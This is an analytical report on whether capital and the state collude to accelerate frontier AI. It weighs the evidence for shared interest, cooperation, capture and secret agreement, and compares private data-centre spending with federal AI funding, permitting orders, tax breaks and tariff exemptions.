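# Do Capital and the State Collude to Accelerate AI Development?

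## What the claim says and how it can be tested

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. A few companies do most of that work, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States and Alibaba and DeepSeek in China. They train and run their models in data centres, large buildings full of specialised chips. A big AI data centre needs at least 100 megawatts of power, roughly as much as 80,000 households use, according to *AI First*, a Climate and Community Institute report by Yau, Haugen and colleagues. A company that builds on this scale soon needs permits, grid connections, favourable tax treatment and licences to sell abroad from a government. Governments want, among other things, economic growth, military tools and a lead over rival countries.

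Critics on the left, on the right and in AI safety argue that investors, AI companies and governments are jointly pushing frontier AI forward faster than it would otherwise go, and some call this collusion. Defenders of the same policies describe it as industrial policy, national security, or a market boom that officials merely watch. If the critics are right, the pace of AI development is partly a political choice that voters could change.

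Capital here means the companies, investors and lenders that finance and own AI development. The state means public authority at every level, including the White House, the Commerce Department, Congress, the courts, county planning boards and the ministries of other countries. These bodies often disagree, so a claim about "the state" is usually a claim about one of them. Industrial policy is government action to make a chosen industry grow faster or differently than it would under market forces alone. Regulatory capture happens when a public body comes to serve the industry it should oversee. Racing dynamics are the pressure on each competitor to go faster, and to spend less on safety, because others might get there first. Collusion, the narrowest of these terms, is a concealed agreement between parties to gain at others' expense.

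### A ladder of relations

Companies and a government can stand in at least four relations, and each one up the ladder takes more evidence to establish.

1. A shared interest. Both sides gain from the same outcome, and neither has to talk to the other. Public statements and a look at who gains are enough to show it.
2. Open cooperation. The two sides coordinate in public view, through contracts, joint announcements, or published requests that published orders then grant. Showing it takes the documents, and ideally a sequence in which one side moves because the other did.
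3. Capture. A public body serves the industry in place of its mandate. Favourable decisions do not establish this, since an official may favour an industry out of conviction. It takes a decision that departs from the mandate, a channel of influence (money, jobs, access), and some reason to think the decision would have gone the other way without that channel.
4. Concealed agreement. The parties settle terms in secret and somebody else pays. Only private records, undisclosed payments, testimony or the findings of a court or investigator can show it.

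Recent American policy offers examples of the first two. In *The Big AI State*, a brief for the research institute Data & Society, Brian Chen (2026) cites an estimate by the economist Jason Furman that US output would have grown at an annual rate of 0.1 percent in the first half of 2025 without investment in data centres and information processing. Any president has reason to keep such spending going, even without lobbying. As for open cooperation, Donald Trump hosted the launch of Stargate at the White House in January 2025. Stargate, a $500 billion private venture of OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX to build data centres, contained no public funds.

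Capture is harder to test. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, points out in its 2025 landscape report that industry figures moved into key policy posts under Trump. The investor David Sacks became the White House "AI czar", and Michael Kratsios came from the company Scale AI to run the Office of Science and Technology Policy. These appointments give the industry a channel of influence, but an administration that already wanted fast AI growth would also hire people who wanted it. The appointments could therefore be an effect of the policy as easily as its cause.

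Even harsh critics rarely make the strongest claim, that capital and the state have secretly agreed to accelerate AI development. In *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, Tim Scott (2026) examined two rival open letters from the AI industry, one for wider access to models and one for a slower frontier. He wrote that their connection "requires no secret agreement", because both take private ownership and public finance for granted. A secret agreement leaves few traces, so a lack of public evidence does not rule one out. But people who use the word "collusion" in its strict sense still need to provide evidence, and they have mostly not done so.

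The military-industrial complex is a precedent for a relation in the middle of the ladder. In his farewell address of January 1961, President Eisenhower warned of its "unwarranted influence, whether sought or unsought". The influence could be unsought because arms makers wanted orders, generals wanted weapons and members of Congress wanted factories in their districts, so budgets could rise without anybody conspiring. Nick Srnicek (2026), in *Silicon Empires*, has a section on a "tech-industrial complex", and AI companies have since joined the older complex too. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all opposed military use of their tools at the start of 2024, and all had changed course within a year, according to Jacobin's *How Big Tech Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Bombs* (2026). The parallel is imperfect because the Pentagon was almost the only buyer of missiles, whereas AI companies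 sell mostly to businesses and consumers, which ought to weaken the state's hold on them.

### Four parts that can come apart

The whole claim contains four smaller ones:

1. Companies and governments want the same thing.
2. They act together to get it.
3. Frontier AI goes faster as a result.
4. The race between developers, and between countries, gets worse as a result.

Evidence for one is often passed off as evidence for another, so it helps to see how each can hold alone.

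The first two parts of the claim are distinct, because a government can work closely with companies that want opposite things. According to a review in Public Seminar (2026), Srnicek argues that the chipmaker Nvidia pushes for open trade because it sells hardware across the globe, while OpenAI and similar start-ups want to restrict foreign access to that hardware. US policy on chip sales to China has swung back and forth accordingly. Companies and the state can also cooperate to slow development. *Pacing the Frontier*, one of the two letters that Scott examined, drew more than 1,300 signatures and asked the US government to back an international effort to slow frontier development deliberately. If Washington agreed, companies and the state would be acting together, but the third part of the claim would be false. By autumn 2026, even the shared wish for speed seemed less certain. The Los Angeles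 Times (2026), in *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls...*, reported that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had echoed a call to slow down, while founders and investors at San Francisco's Tech Week praised the White House, which did not want a slowdown.

The third part of the claim is the hardest to prove. Suppose a federal agency waives an environmental review for a data centre. If the developer has to wait two years for a transformer anyway, the centre opens no sooner. Economists use the word additionality for the part of an outcome that would not have happened without the public measure, and only that part counts as acceleration. Yau and colleagues claim that huge building programmes can go up fast "when the interests of state and capital are aligned", and they offer the data centre boom as proof. Yet they also describe years-long backlogs for transformers and switchgear,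 and they doubt that manufacturers could meaningfully speed up production of some of these parts even if they wanted to. They are also writing about buildings and power lines. A country can build data centres quickly and see little extra progress in models if researchers or ideas are the scarce input, or if the new capacity goes to serving existing customers.

AI development can also accelerate without joint action by companies and the state. Yau and colleagues argue that low corporate tax rates left the big technology companies with large cash reserves to spend on AI. The tax rates could have this effect even if nobody in Congress had frontier AI in mind.

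The fourth part does not follow from the third. Suppose public support brings every developer's next model forward by three months. The developers stay in the same order and have no new reason to cut corners, though everyone else has three months less to prepare. Now suppose chips and electricity already limit all of them, so subsidies add no speed, but officials keep telling companies that a pause would hand the lead to China. Companies might still shorten their safety tests. Testing whether development has sped up therefore requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise, while testing for a race requires evidence of how long developers test before release, what they spend on safety, and whether they change either in response to rivals.

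### Who makes the claim, and in what form

The critics agree on the closeness of companies and government and disagree on who is leading whom.

The AI Now Institute sees companies as the leading party. In its 2025 report, it argues that the story of a US–China "arms race" wins AI firms patronage from their own government and perhaps from others, shields them from regulation, and makes them look too strategically important to fail. The institute says the newer version of this story dates to the Biden years and adds subsidies, direct investment and export controls (legal limits on selling advanced chips abroad) to lighter rules, so it does not treat the pattern as one president's doing. It also notes that the export controls hurt some firms by shutting Nvidia and the cloud company Oracle out of markets they wanted. Yau and colleagues go further and write of a "corporate takeover of state capacity",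 which is a claim of capture and must meet the standard of evidence for capture.

Chen argues that the Trump government is organising the AI market, whereas most commentary saw it as deregulating AI. It derisks data centres and power plants, meaning that it makes private investment in them safer or its returns more certain. It also uses loans, guarantees and diplomacy to open foreign markets for American AI, and buys shares in suppliers of chips and minerals. But Chen writes that private money for AI was never short, so derisking does more to sustain investment than to produce it, and he calls the public sums so far "modest". Both points weaken the simple claim that state support speeds up AI development. Chen offers strong evidence of open cooperation, drawn largely from published orders and deals, but much less evidence that the policy produced investment that would not have happened anyway.

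Srnicek's book sits between these positions. Silicon Valley used to want free trade, free-flowing data and little government, but he argues that AI has made it need land, water, minerals and energy in quantities that only a willing state can help to secure. Companies seek the state's support for different reasons. Čerkez (2026), in *AI interregnum*, stresses the book's distinction between the big platforms and a "new tech right" of smaller firms such as Palantir and Anduril, which depend more directly on government contracts. Srnicek concludes that the bargain is fragile and that there is no settled ruling bloc. In The Nerd Reich's podcast episode *AI Empire and Tech's Quest for Power*, the journalist Karen Hao similarly described a "tenuous alliance" in which company and state are each trying to absorb the other. Common Wealth's *US Big Tech and the US Government* (2026) treats a "close,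 conflictual" relationship as a structural feature of American technology. On this reading, quarrels between companies and the state do not refute the claim. That is plausible, but it makes the claim harder to test. If both harmony and conflict confirm the alliance, a test has to specify what would count against it.

Some versions of the claim don't require a bargain between firms and the state. Anne Alexander's Marxist account, *The AI arms race*, holds that competition between firms and competition between states have fused, and that this drives AI production to ever larger scale. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), an AI safety paper, starts from the observation that states have treated their citizens tolerably well partly because they needed them as taxpayers, workers and soldiers. If AI does the work, a state can live on taxes from AI profits, much as an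 oil state lives on oil, and it has less reason to listen to the public. Firms meanwhile use their growing wealth to shape policy, which brings them more wealth, and rivalry between countries pushes each government to adopt AI early. None of this requires "any coordinated power-seeking". The argument concerns incentives under much more capable AI, so it is little help in judging whether a given tax break in 2025 sped up AI development. It adds a mechanism by which the shared interest, the first part of the claim, could strengthen over time without anyone choosing it.

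Critics on the right object to the state acting as an owner. Senator Rand Paul, a Republican, called the government's purchase of 9.9 percent of the chipmaker Intel "a step towards socialism", and the same objection would apply to a public rescue of an AI company. Trump's coalition is also divided between the technology investors who joined it and the populists who were already there. According to a column in The Japan Times (2025), that tension could be one of the coalition's deepest.

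These critics disagree about the remedy. Chen wants to redirect state power towards workers and the public, while Paul wants less state power. Many in AI safety want binding rules on the companies. David Robinson, who until recently was a leader on OpenAI's safety team, shares that view and told the Los Angeles Times that the voluntary safety accord of September 2026 "is no substitute for hard law".

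### How defenders describe the same facts

Much of what the critics list is decades old and can be defended as ordinary industrial policy. The American government paid directly for technology research from the 1950s through the 1980s, as the AI Now Institute itself recounts, and a federal programme for small-business research later reduced the risk that venture capitalists carried. Chen quotes what he regards as an increasingly mainstream view, that "government should play a role in shaping industries based on vital national priorities". Someone who holds this view can accept the second part of the claim without seeing anything wrong in it. The remaining disagreement is over the terms of government support, mainly whether the public gets a share of the gains in return for the risks it takes on. Chen finds no mechanism for that in the federal aid to data centres.

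Others say that security leaves no choice. Trump promised to use "every tool at our disposal" to build the most powerful AI infrastructure on the planet. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, wrote that "our adversaries will not pause to indulge in theatrical debates" about military technology. People who argue this way accept the third part of the claim and welcome it, because they want acceleration. Karp's company profits from the threat he describes, which is a reason to check the threat independently but does not prove him wrong. The AI Now Institute makes the more substantive objection that past support for national monopolies did not reliably make nations more competitive.

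On the market reading, the third part of the claim is false, because investors saw a valuable technology and government mostly followed or got out of the way. Stargate's lack of public money fits this reading. So does the two-thirds share of a $27 billion investment in AI that Amazon, Google and Microsoft alone supplied in 2023, a figure Čerkez takes from Srnicek. Yau and colleagues reply that no such free market exists, because subsidies, tax rates and missing rules made the boom possible. Both could be partly right, since public policy may have been a necessary background for decades and still explain little of the sudden rise in spending.

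Finally, some states discipline their companies. In the clearest case, China from late 2020 fined its technology giants and blocked mergers and the $34 billion share offering of the payments company Ant Group, to curb what officials called the "disorderly expansion of capital". The American government took no board seats at Intel in return for its $8.9 billion. Chen saw no sign that it was eager to steer companies through its shareholdings, though he did not rule out that it might pressure them by threatening to sell. Simon Chesterman, in *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025), thinks that power is instead moving from governments to companies, and compares today's technology giants with the East India Company, which once had its own army.

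American elections can shift that balance too. In November 2026 Democrats swept the midterms after campaigning against technology elites, data centres and AI's threat to jobs. Tan, Griffith and Schleifer expect subpoenas or investigations to follow (*Tech billionaires face tricky political waters after Democratic sweep*).

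## Private and public money in frontier AI

Money is the easiest channel between government and AI companies to measure, because listed companies and federal agencies both publish accounts. In 2025 the four largest American builders of data centres spent about a hundred times what the federal government budgeted for AI research. Including chip subsidies and military purchases in public spending narrows the gap, but it remains wide on any reasonable count.

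### Private money

Private investors, such as venture capital firms, put $285.9 billion into American AI companies in 2025, 160 percent more than the year before, according to the *AI Index Report 2026*, the yearly survey by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. The total covers much more than frontier AI, including drug discovery, self-driving cars and legal software, but $163.6 billion of it went to generative AI, which produces text, images or code. A few deals dominate, including a single round in which OpenAI raised $40 billion.

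Capital expenditure, or capex, is what a company spends on assets that last for years. At the big technology companies it now goes mainly into data centres, chips and power supply. Fitzgerald (2026) calculates in *Follow the CAPEX* that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier. They expect to spend $720–740 billion in 2026, up from the roughly $640 billion they planned in January. The same four spent $410 billion in 2025, according to *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026...* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). These totals are worldwide and include assets with little connection to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. They leave out Oracle, xAI and the specialist companies that build data centres for rent.

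The laboratories' revenue is much smaller. According to Stanford HAI, OpenAI was earning at a rate of $25 billion a year in early 2026 and Anthropic at $19 billion, while xAI and the French company Mistral were each near $400 million. Reuters (2026), in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, later put Anthropic's rate above $65 billion by the end of July, and Axios (2026), in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*, reported a similar rate for OpenAI in September. Both reports relied on unnamed sources.

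Adding investment, capex and revenue together counts much of the same money more than once. Suppose a fund puts $10 billion into OpenAI, which counts as private investment. OpenAI then uses most of it to rent computers from a cloud company such as Microsoft or Oracle, and the rent pays for data centres that the cloud company has already booked as capex. Customers' subscriptions, which count as OpenAI's revenue, also go towards this rent. OpenAI spent about $16 billion on computing in 2025, and Stanford HAI notes that such spending is mostly rent for cloud capacity. Chip suppliers also invest in some of their own customers, so the same money can circulate more than once.

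Capex is the best of the three for a comparison with public money, since it measures spending on the buildings and machines that frontier AI runs on and shows who pays for them. For years the big companies paid for data centres out of the profits of older businesses such as advertising, online retail and office software, but those profits no longer cover everything. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*, an Italian news report from LaC News24. It also cites a Bank of America estimate that the largest cloud companies' capex could reach $1,163 billion in 2027 and leave them with a cash shortfall of about $163 billion. A company has little use for government help with finance when it builds from its own cash, but more when it borrows.

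### Federal research budgets

The main official count of federal AI research spending is the *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), from the White House's National Science and Technology Council. Each agency reports what it spends on dedicated AI programmes and how much of its other computing research, such as robotics or data analysis, also advances AI. Together these came to $3.9 billion for fiscal 2024 and an estimated $4.2 billion for fiscal 2025, both provided by Congress. (The federal fiscal year begins in October of the previous calendar year.) For fiscal 2026 the president requested just over $2.8 billion, a third less than the 2025 estimate.

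The administration promised American dominance in AI but asked Congress to spend less on AI research. Its request would have cut AI research at the National Science Foundation, which pays for much of the country's academic computer science, from about $890 million to $517 million. The National Science and Technology Council attributes the lower request partly to a search for efficiency and partly to the fact that high-priority fields tend to end up with more than the president first asks for. Congress largely preserved core research funding when it finished the 2026 budget in January, according to the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts*. AI research funding for 2026 is therefore probably closer to the $4.2 billion than to the $2.8 billion. The administration then asked for cuts again for 2027.

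Most of this money has little to do with frontier models. The largest funder in fiscal 2025 was the National Institutes of Health, with nearly $1.3 billion, or 30 percent of the total. The Department of Agriculture had over $100 million. These figures fit the White House document's description of federal research as something that "intentionally complements industry investments". A grant for medical image analysis may be worthwhile, but it does little to speed up the next model from OpenAI or Google.

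Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025 to speed up scientific discovery with AI, and he put the Energy Department in charge. The order gave the programme no budget, because only Congress can appropriate money. The Energy Department, including its nuclear weapons agency, had about $646 million for AI research in fiscal 2025. Half a year before the mission began, the White House asked Congress for $531 million for fiscal 2026. Even if Congress had doubled that amount, it would have equalled only about half a day of spending by the four companies.

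### Chips and the military

The largest direct public sum went to semiconductors. Congress appropriated $52.7 billion in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, including $39 billion for factories, with most of the rest for research. The government later turned part of this money into its Intel stake. How much of the subsidy supported frontier AI is a matter of judgment, because the factories also make chips for cars, phones and weapons, and the main purpose was to move production to the United States. A subsidy that puts a factory in Arizona instead of Taiwan makes supply more secure, but it adds to the world's stock of AI chips only if the manufacturer would otherwise have built less.

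Pentagon spending on AI is harder to measure because no single budget line contains it. Research came to about $855 million in fiscal 2025, including work by DARPA, the department's agency for speculative research. The Pentagon requested much more for autonomous systems, $13.4 billion for fiscal 2026, mostly for drones and other uncrewed vehicles. A drone that finds its own target uses AI, but it doesn't need a frontier model, and most of the money goes to companies that build vehicles. Classified programmes would add an unknown amount to the total.

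Another way to measure public support is to count what agencies have committed to pay. Stanford HAI did this from procurement records and found $20.4 billion between 2013 and 2024, including about $5.9 billion in 2024. Grants made up $15.9 billion of the total, contracts $3.9 billion, and "other transaction agreements" about $650 million. These agreements are flexible contracts, exempt from many of the usual purchasing rules, that agencies often use for prototypes. The commitments overlap heavily with the research budgets, which agencies largely pay out as grants, so adding the two series would count much of the same money twice.

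The contracts are mostly small, with a median value of about $150,000, and go to companies that few people associate with AI. The largest contractor by total value was ECS, an information technology company from Virginia. The Defense Department accounted for 74 percent of the $810 million that the government committed in 2024 through contracts and other transaction agreements.

In June 2025, OpenAI signed an agreement with the Pentagon, and in July the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced similar agreements with Anthropic, Google and xAI, one of which later ended in a dispute over terms of use. Each of the four had a ceiling of $200 million. Together that is $800 million, almost as much as all federal AI contracts and other transaction agreements of 2024. The ceiling is only the most the government may pay, and the Pentagon committed just under $2 million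 when it signed with OpenAI.

The money is minor for the laboratories other than xAI. The $200 million ceiling equals 0.8 percent of OpenAI's yearly revenue at the early 2026 rate, and about 1 percent of Anthropic's. At the rates reported for late summer, it would be around 0.3 percent for either company. The share was larger when they signed because their revenue was lower, but the yearly share would be smaller if the agreements run for more than a year. For xAI, the ceiling equals almost half of the $428 million in yearly revenue that Stanford HAI gives.

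### The ratios

The table sets the main figures side by side. The rows overlap and should not be added up.

| Item | Amount | Year and status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private investment in US AI companies | $285.9 billion | 2025, invested | Stanford HAI |
| Capex of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta | $410 billion | 2025, spent | Tom's Hardware |
| Capex of the same four | $720–740 billion | 2026, company plans | Fitzgerald |
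| Federal AI research | $4.2 billion | Fiscal 2025, estimated from enacted budgets | National Science and Technology Council |
| Federal AI research | $2.8 billion | Fiscal 2026, requested | National Science and Technology Council |
| Federal AI grants, contracts and other agreements | $5.9 billion | 2024, committed | Stanford HAI |
| Semiconductor subsidies and research | $52.7 billion | Appropriated in 2022 for several years | CHIPS and Science Act |
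| Military autonomous systems | $13.4 billion | Fiscal 2026, requested | Pentagon |
| Agreements with four AI companies | $0.8 billion | 2025, combined ceiling | Pentagon |

For 2025, the four companies' capex is 98 times federal AI research funding. For 2026, it is roughly 260 times the requested funding, or about 174 times if Congress kept funding at its 2025 level. The gap is widening whatever happens to the federal budget, because private spending has grown so fast.

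This ratio arguably understates the public share, because capex includes some spending abroad and some unrelated to AI, while research budgets exclude chip factories and weapons. The count most favourable to the critics adds the whole request for autonomous systems and a fifth of the CHIPS money, as if the government spread it evenly over five years, to the $4.2 billion for AI research. The total is about $28 billion for 2026. Even if only half of the capex is for AI in the United States, public money is still less than 8 percent of private money, and most of it is for drones and chip factories.

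This supports the view, which Chen shares, that AI never lacked private money. It is evidence against any version of the collusion claim in which taxpayers directly finance the boom.

### Who owns the computers

Governments used to own the most powerful computers. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers about 500 systems worldwide that could train large AI models. In 2019 companies held less than 40 percent of these systems' total computing performance, while governments and universities held about 60 percent. By 2025 the private share had risen to about 80 percent and the public share had fallen to about 15 percent. Systems with mixed ownership, including private projects that received more than a quarter of their funding from a government, account for the rest.

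The performance of the leading public computers grew 1.9-fold each year, while that of the leading company computers grew 2.7-fold, a difference that compounds to a factor of about eight over six years. Their costs diverged too. Summit, the Energy Department computer that led the field in 2019, had about $200 million worth of hardware, and its most expensive successors, Frontier and El Capitan, cost about $600 million each. Colossus, xAI's system in Memphis, had an estimated $7 billion worth of hardware by March 2025. That is 35 times the ceiling of xAI's agreement with the Pentagon, so even at xAI, which had the least revenue of the four laboratories, the military money would have paid for only a small part of the computers.

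The dataset is seriously incomplete. It covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputing capacity, so a single large system could change the public and private shares. But governments disclose more about their machines than companies do, so the missing capacity is mostly private and the true shift toward private ownership is probably larger. Public agencies can also rent private computers through the cloud, so ownership shares don't show how much computing each sector uses.

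Pilz and colleagues attribute the shift to commercial success. In 2019 the leading machines served many kinds of scientific research. Then companies trained models that people wanted to pay for, such as OpenAI's GPT-3, and investors funded bigger machines, which produced better models and attracted more investment. Government plays almost no part in this account. The explanation fits the timing, since private spending took off after the products appeared, but Pilz and colleagues infer the cause from that timing and do not test it.

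### When the state paid

Frontier AI is financed differently from both the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, and the Apollo programme, which put astronauts on the moon. People in the industry often compare AI to one or the other, and the White House compared the Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project when it launched the mission.

The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion in 1940s dollars, or close to $30 billion at 2020 prices. Apollo cost about $26 billion between 1960 and 1973, or about $260 billion at 2020 prices. At their pace in the third quarter of 2026, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spend the equivalent of a Manhattan Project in a little over two weeks. They plan to spend about twice the cost of Apollo in 2026, after adjusting for inflation since 2020. The economy has grown a great deal since those programmes, so share of GDP is a fairer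 measure. The Congressional Research Service estimated that each programme took about 0.4 percent of GDP in its peak year. The four companies' capital spending for 2026 would be more than 2 percent of American GDP, although some of the data centres are in other countries.

The larger difference is that in both programmes the government set the goal, paid for the work and owned the result, while private firms worked under contract. DuPont, for example, built and ran the plutonium works at Hanford for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. Public funding also meant that the government could stop work by cutting the budget. When NASA's budget shrank around 1970, the agency cancelled three planned moon landings. Congress can't stop frontier AI this way. If it ended all federal AI research, the effects would reach universities and hospitals long before OpenAI or Google. To slow the companies down,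 Congress would have to pass a law that binds them or withhold something other than money.

### What budgets do not record

Government can also help a company without spending anything, and the kind of budgets used so far will not record that help. Tax breaks and tariff exemptions reduce what the Treasury collects, so they do not appear in any agency's spending. If an agency leases land for a data centre below the market rent, the difference is a subsidy, but nobody records it as one. Lenders may also charge a company less interest if they expect the government to rescue it, and the public pays nothing unless the rescue happens.

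With private spending this high, even small concessions are worth a lot. A measure that made the four companies' building plans for 2026 just 1 percent cheaper would save them about $7 billion, more than the entire federal budget for AI research. Similarly, an implied guarantee that lowered the interest rate on the $218 billion of new bonds by half a percentage point would save the companies about $1.1 billion a year. The second figure is only illustrative, because lenders already consider the issuers very safe. A guarantee would matter more to a laboratory or data centre builder with heavy debts and no profits.

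The ratio of one to a hundred measures only direct payment. It leaves out the forms of state help that are likely to be largest, so it doesn't show that the state is a bystander. But the critics can't assume that the missing items are large either. They have to count each one, with the same care about what would have happened anyway. The companies and their employees also pay taxes to the state.

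### Small sums, early or in the right place

The best argument for the importance of public money is that it came early, even though private money is larger in total. A grant that trains a researcher or supports work on an unfashionable idea may cost very little and lead to an industry decades later. Academic institutions produced about 65 percent of large-scale machine learning models in 2012 but only 10 percent by 2023, according to research that Pilz and colleagues cite. Public grants helped fund the universities' work while they led the field.

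The procurement records only partly fit this story. By Stanford HAI's count, the federal government committed $740 million to AI from 2013 through 2017, and more than half of the $20.4 billion came in 2023 and 2024, after the private boom was well under way. The count may understate the early years because it includes money only from the point at which an award mentions AI, and it leaves out everything before 2013. Public research seems to have helped create the field, but it seems to explain little of the rise in spending since 2022.

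A small sum can also matter by removing a bottleneck. In the spring of 2025, Pilz and colleagues expected electricity to be the main limit on larger AI supercomputers. If the trends they found continued, the leading system of 2030 would need 9 gigawatts, the output of nine nuclear reactors, while the supply of chips and capital looked sufficient. Companies already seem to have more money than they can spend on schedule. Fitzgerald reports that in October 2026 Microsoft cut its capex plan for the year from $175 billion to $170 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering data centre capacity. The $5 billion it could not spend on time was more than a year of federal funding for AI research. More cash would not have helped Microsoft, but a permit or a grid connection might have, depending on what delayed the suppliers, and it would have cost the Treasury almost nothing.

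## How government makes data centres cheaper and faster to build

Many of the steps in building a data centre need a public decision, so a company can't avoid every delay by spending more. Suppose a planned data centre will draw 300 megawatts and hold $10 billion worth of servers. Its developer needs land with the right zoning, permits for any wetland on the site or any large generator beside it, and a connection to a grid that may need expanding first. The servers may be subject to a tariff when they enter the country and sales tax when the company buys them, and federal tax law determines how soon the company can deduct their cost.

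On 23 July 2025, Trump combined the federal measures for speeding up data centre construction and making it cheaper in Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025). The order covers data centres that need more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI. Power plants, transmission lines, chip factories and other projects that supply these data centres also qualify if they meet one of four tests: the sponsor has committed at least $500 million, the project adds more than 100 megawatts of demand, it protects national security, or one of four cabinet secretaries designates it. The fourth test lets the administration help almost any project in the supply chain.

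### Land

Most data centres stand on private land, where a city or county controls the zoning. Building on federal land lets developers bypass local government. On 14 January 2025, in the last week of his term, Joe Biden signed an order to lease federal sites for AI infrastructure, on condition that developers supplied new clean power. Trump revoked it six months later with an order that kept the leasing but dropped the clean-power condition. Chen points out that Trump's order mirrors parts of Biden's policy. Under it, the Interior and Energy departments offer sites after consulting the industry, and the Pentagon can lease land on military bases.

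The Energy Department named four sites for data centres in July 2025: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. All four belonged to the country's nuclear programme. Paducah used to enrich uranium, which takes enormous amounts of electricity, so such sites are probably attractive as much for their power lines as for their land.

The Interior Department controls far more land. The department's US Geological Survey found that at least 91.3 million acres of it, an area about the size of Montana, could host data centres, ProPublica reported. That is enough for more than a million sites the size of an 80-acre project that the department approved in Nevada. The estimate is of physical capacity, and no plausible building programme would use more than a tiny fraction of the land. The department's Bureau of Land Management was reviewing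 applications for only about 15 data centres, along with 17 related projects such as power plants.

Developers were therefore never short of land, and federal property matters because of who decides whether a project there goes ahead. ProPublica notes that local and state procedures have slowed or halted many projects, whereas the public has fewer ways to stop one on federal land.

### Environmental review

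The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major decisions, such as leasing land or granting a permit. An agency usually writes a short environmental assessment first. If the effects could be significant, it writes a much longer environmental impact statement. It can skip both if the decision falls under a categorical exclusion, a class of actions that normally have no significant effect. Agencies have long used these exclusions for routine work such as maintenance.

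Trump's order told agencies to list existing exclusions that could help data centres, and told the White House's Council on Environmental Quality to work with them on new ones. An agency can adopt another agency's exclusion. The order also presumes that federal financial help worth less than half of a project's cost does not trigger NEPA. Chen objects that communities lose opportunities to comment on or oppose a project.

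How much time this saves depends on the site. A data centre on private land that needs no federal permit or money does not have to go through NEPA, so an exclusion saves it no time. The order can help more with projects that affect wetlands or use federal land, and with the pipelines and power lines that serve a data centre. Under the order, the Army is to consider a new nationwide permit for work in streams and wetlands, and wildlife agencies are to cover ten years of common construction activities in one review instead of reviewing each project separately.

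The order also required the Commerce Department to launch an initiative offering loans, loan guarantees, grants, tax incentives and offtake agreements, in which the government promises to buy a project's output. But the order can't fund any of this itself, because it applies only "subject to the availability of appropriations".

### Taxes, tariffs and the price of delay

A company normally deducts the cost of a server from its taxable profit over several years. In July 2025 Congress restored a rule that lets companies deduct the full cost of most equipment in the first year. The total deduction stays the same, but the company gets its tax savings sooner and can use the money in the meantime.

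To see what this is worth, suppose the owner of the hypothetical data centre pays tax at 21 percent and uses a discount rate of 8 percent, meaning that it values $1.08 next year the same as a dollar today.

- If the owner deducts the $10 billion evenly over five years, it saves $420 million in tax at the end of each year. Those savings are worth $1.68 billion today.
- If it deducts everything in year one, it saves $2.1 billion at the end of that year, which is worth $1.94 billion today.

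The difference is about $267 million, or 2.7 percent of the price. This simplified calculation overstates what Congress changed in 2025, because the old rules already put more of the deductions in the early years and would still have let companies write off 40 percent at once in 2025. Accounting for both, the gain on servers bought that year falls to roughly 1.4 percent. A laboratory that makes no profit has no tax bill to cut, so it has to carry the deduction forward or hope that the cloud company it rents from passes on some of the savings.

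A delay can cost the owner far more than the faster write-off saves. At the same discount rate, if all of the data centre's revenue arrives one year late, its present value falls by about 7.4 percent. If that revenue was worth $10 billion today, just enough to pay for the servers, the owner loses about $740 million, nearly three times the gain from the faster write-off. This simplified calculation assumes that the owner has already paid for the servers and they sit idle. An owner who can postpone the purchase loses much less, because the costs move back along with the revenue. The loss could also be larger, because AI chips go out of date quickly and a rival may win the customers in the meantime. Saving a year on a permit or grid connection can therefore be worth more than a tax break, if that was what held the project up.

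Tariff exemptions are harder to classify. The administration announced sweeping tariffs in April 2025 and exempted computers, servers and chips within days. The relief for computer equipment came to an estimated $19 billion in 2025, more than four times that year's federal budget for AI research. This was a large advantage over other importers, who had to pay, but it left server buyers no better off than in 2024, because it only spared them a new tax. The exemption kept the tariffs from slowing data centre construction, but did not make it faster than it would have been without any tariffs.

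More than thirty states also exempt data centre equipment from sales tax. At a rate of 6 percent, the exemption would save the hypothetical owner $600 million, over twice the benefit of the federal write-off. But states compete for the same projects. If Ohio's exemption attracts a data centre that would otherwise have gone to Virginia, it has changed the location and perhaps added nothing to the country's computing capacity.

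In a letter to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy on 27 October 2025, OpenAI proposed extending the Advanced Manufacturing Investment Credit, a 35 percent tax credit that Congress had created for chip factories, to AI data centres, AI server makers, and grid equipment such as transformers. On $10 billion of servers, the credit would be worth $3.5 billion, about thirteen times the gain from the immediate write-off. The letter is good evidence that a leading laboratory wanted public money to lower the cost of building. However, OpenAI made the request openly, and a request alone doesn't show that the government agreed.

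### The permitting act of December 2026

An executive order can only direct agencies within existing law. Congress changed the law with the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA). Senators from both parties released the bill on 30 September 2026. It focuses mainly on energy infrastructure but also covers transport, housing and mining, according to *How the Permitting Deal Works* (2026), an explainer from the Institute for Progress, a think tank that favours the bill. The Senate passed it in November by 62 votes to 33 and the House on 1 December by 249 to 176, according to CBS News' *House passes permitting reform bill that divided Democrats, sending it to Trump*. Trump signed it on 3 December, as the White House's *President Trump Signs Landmark Permitting Reform to Cut Energy Bills* (2026) announced.

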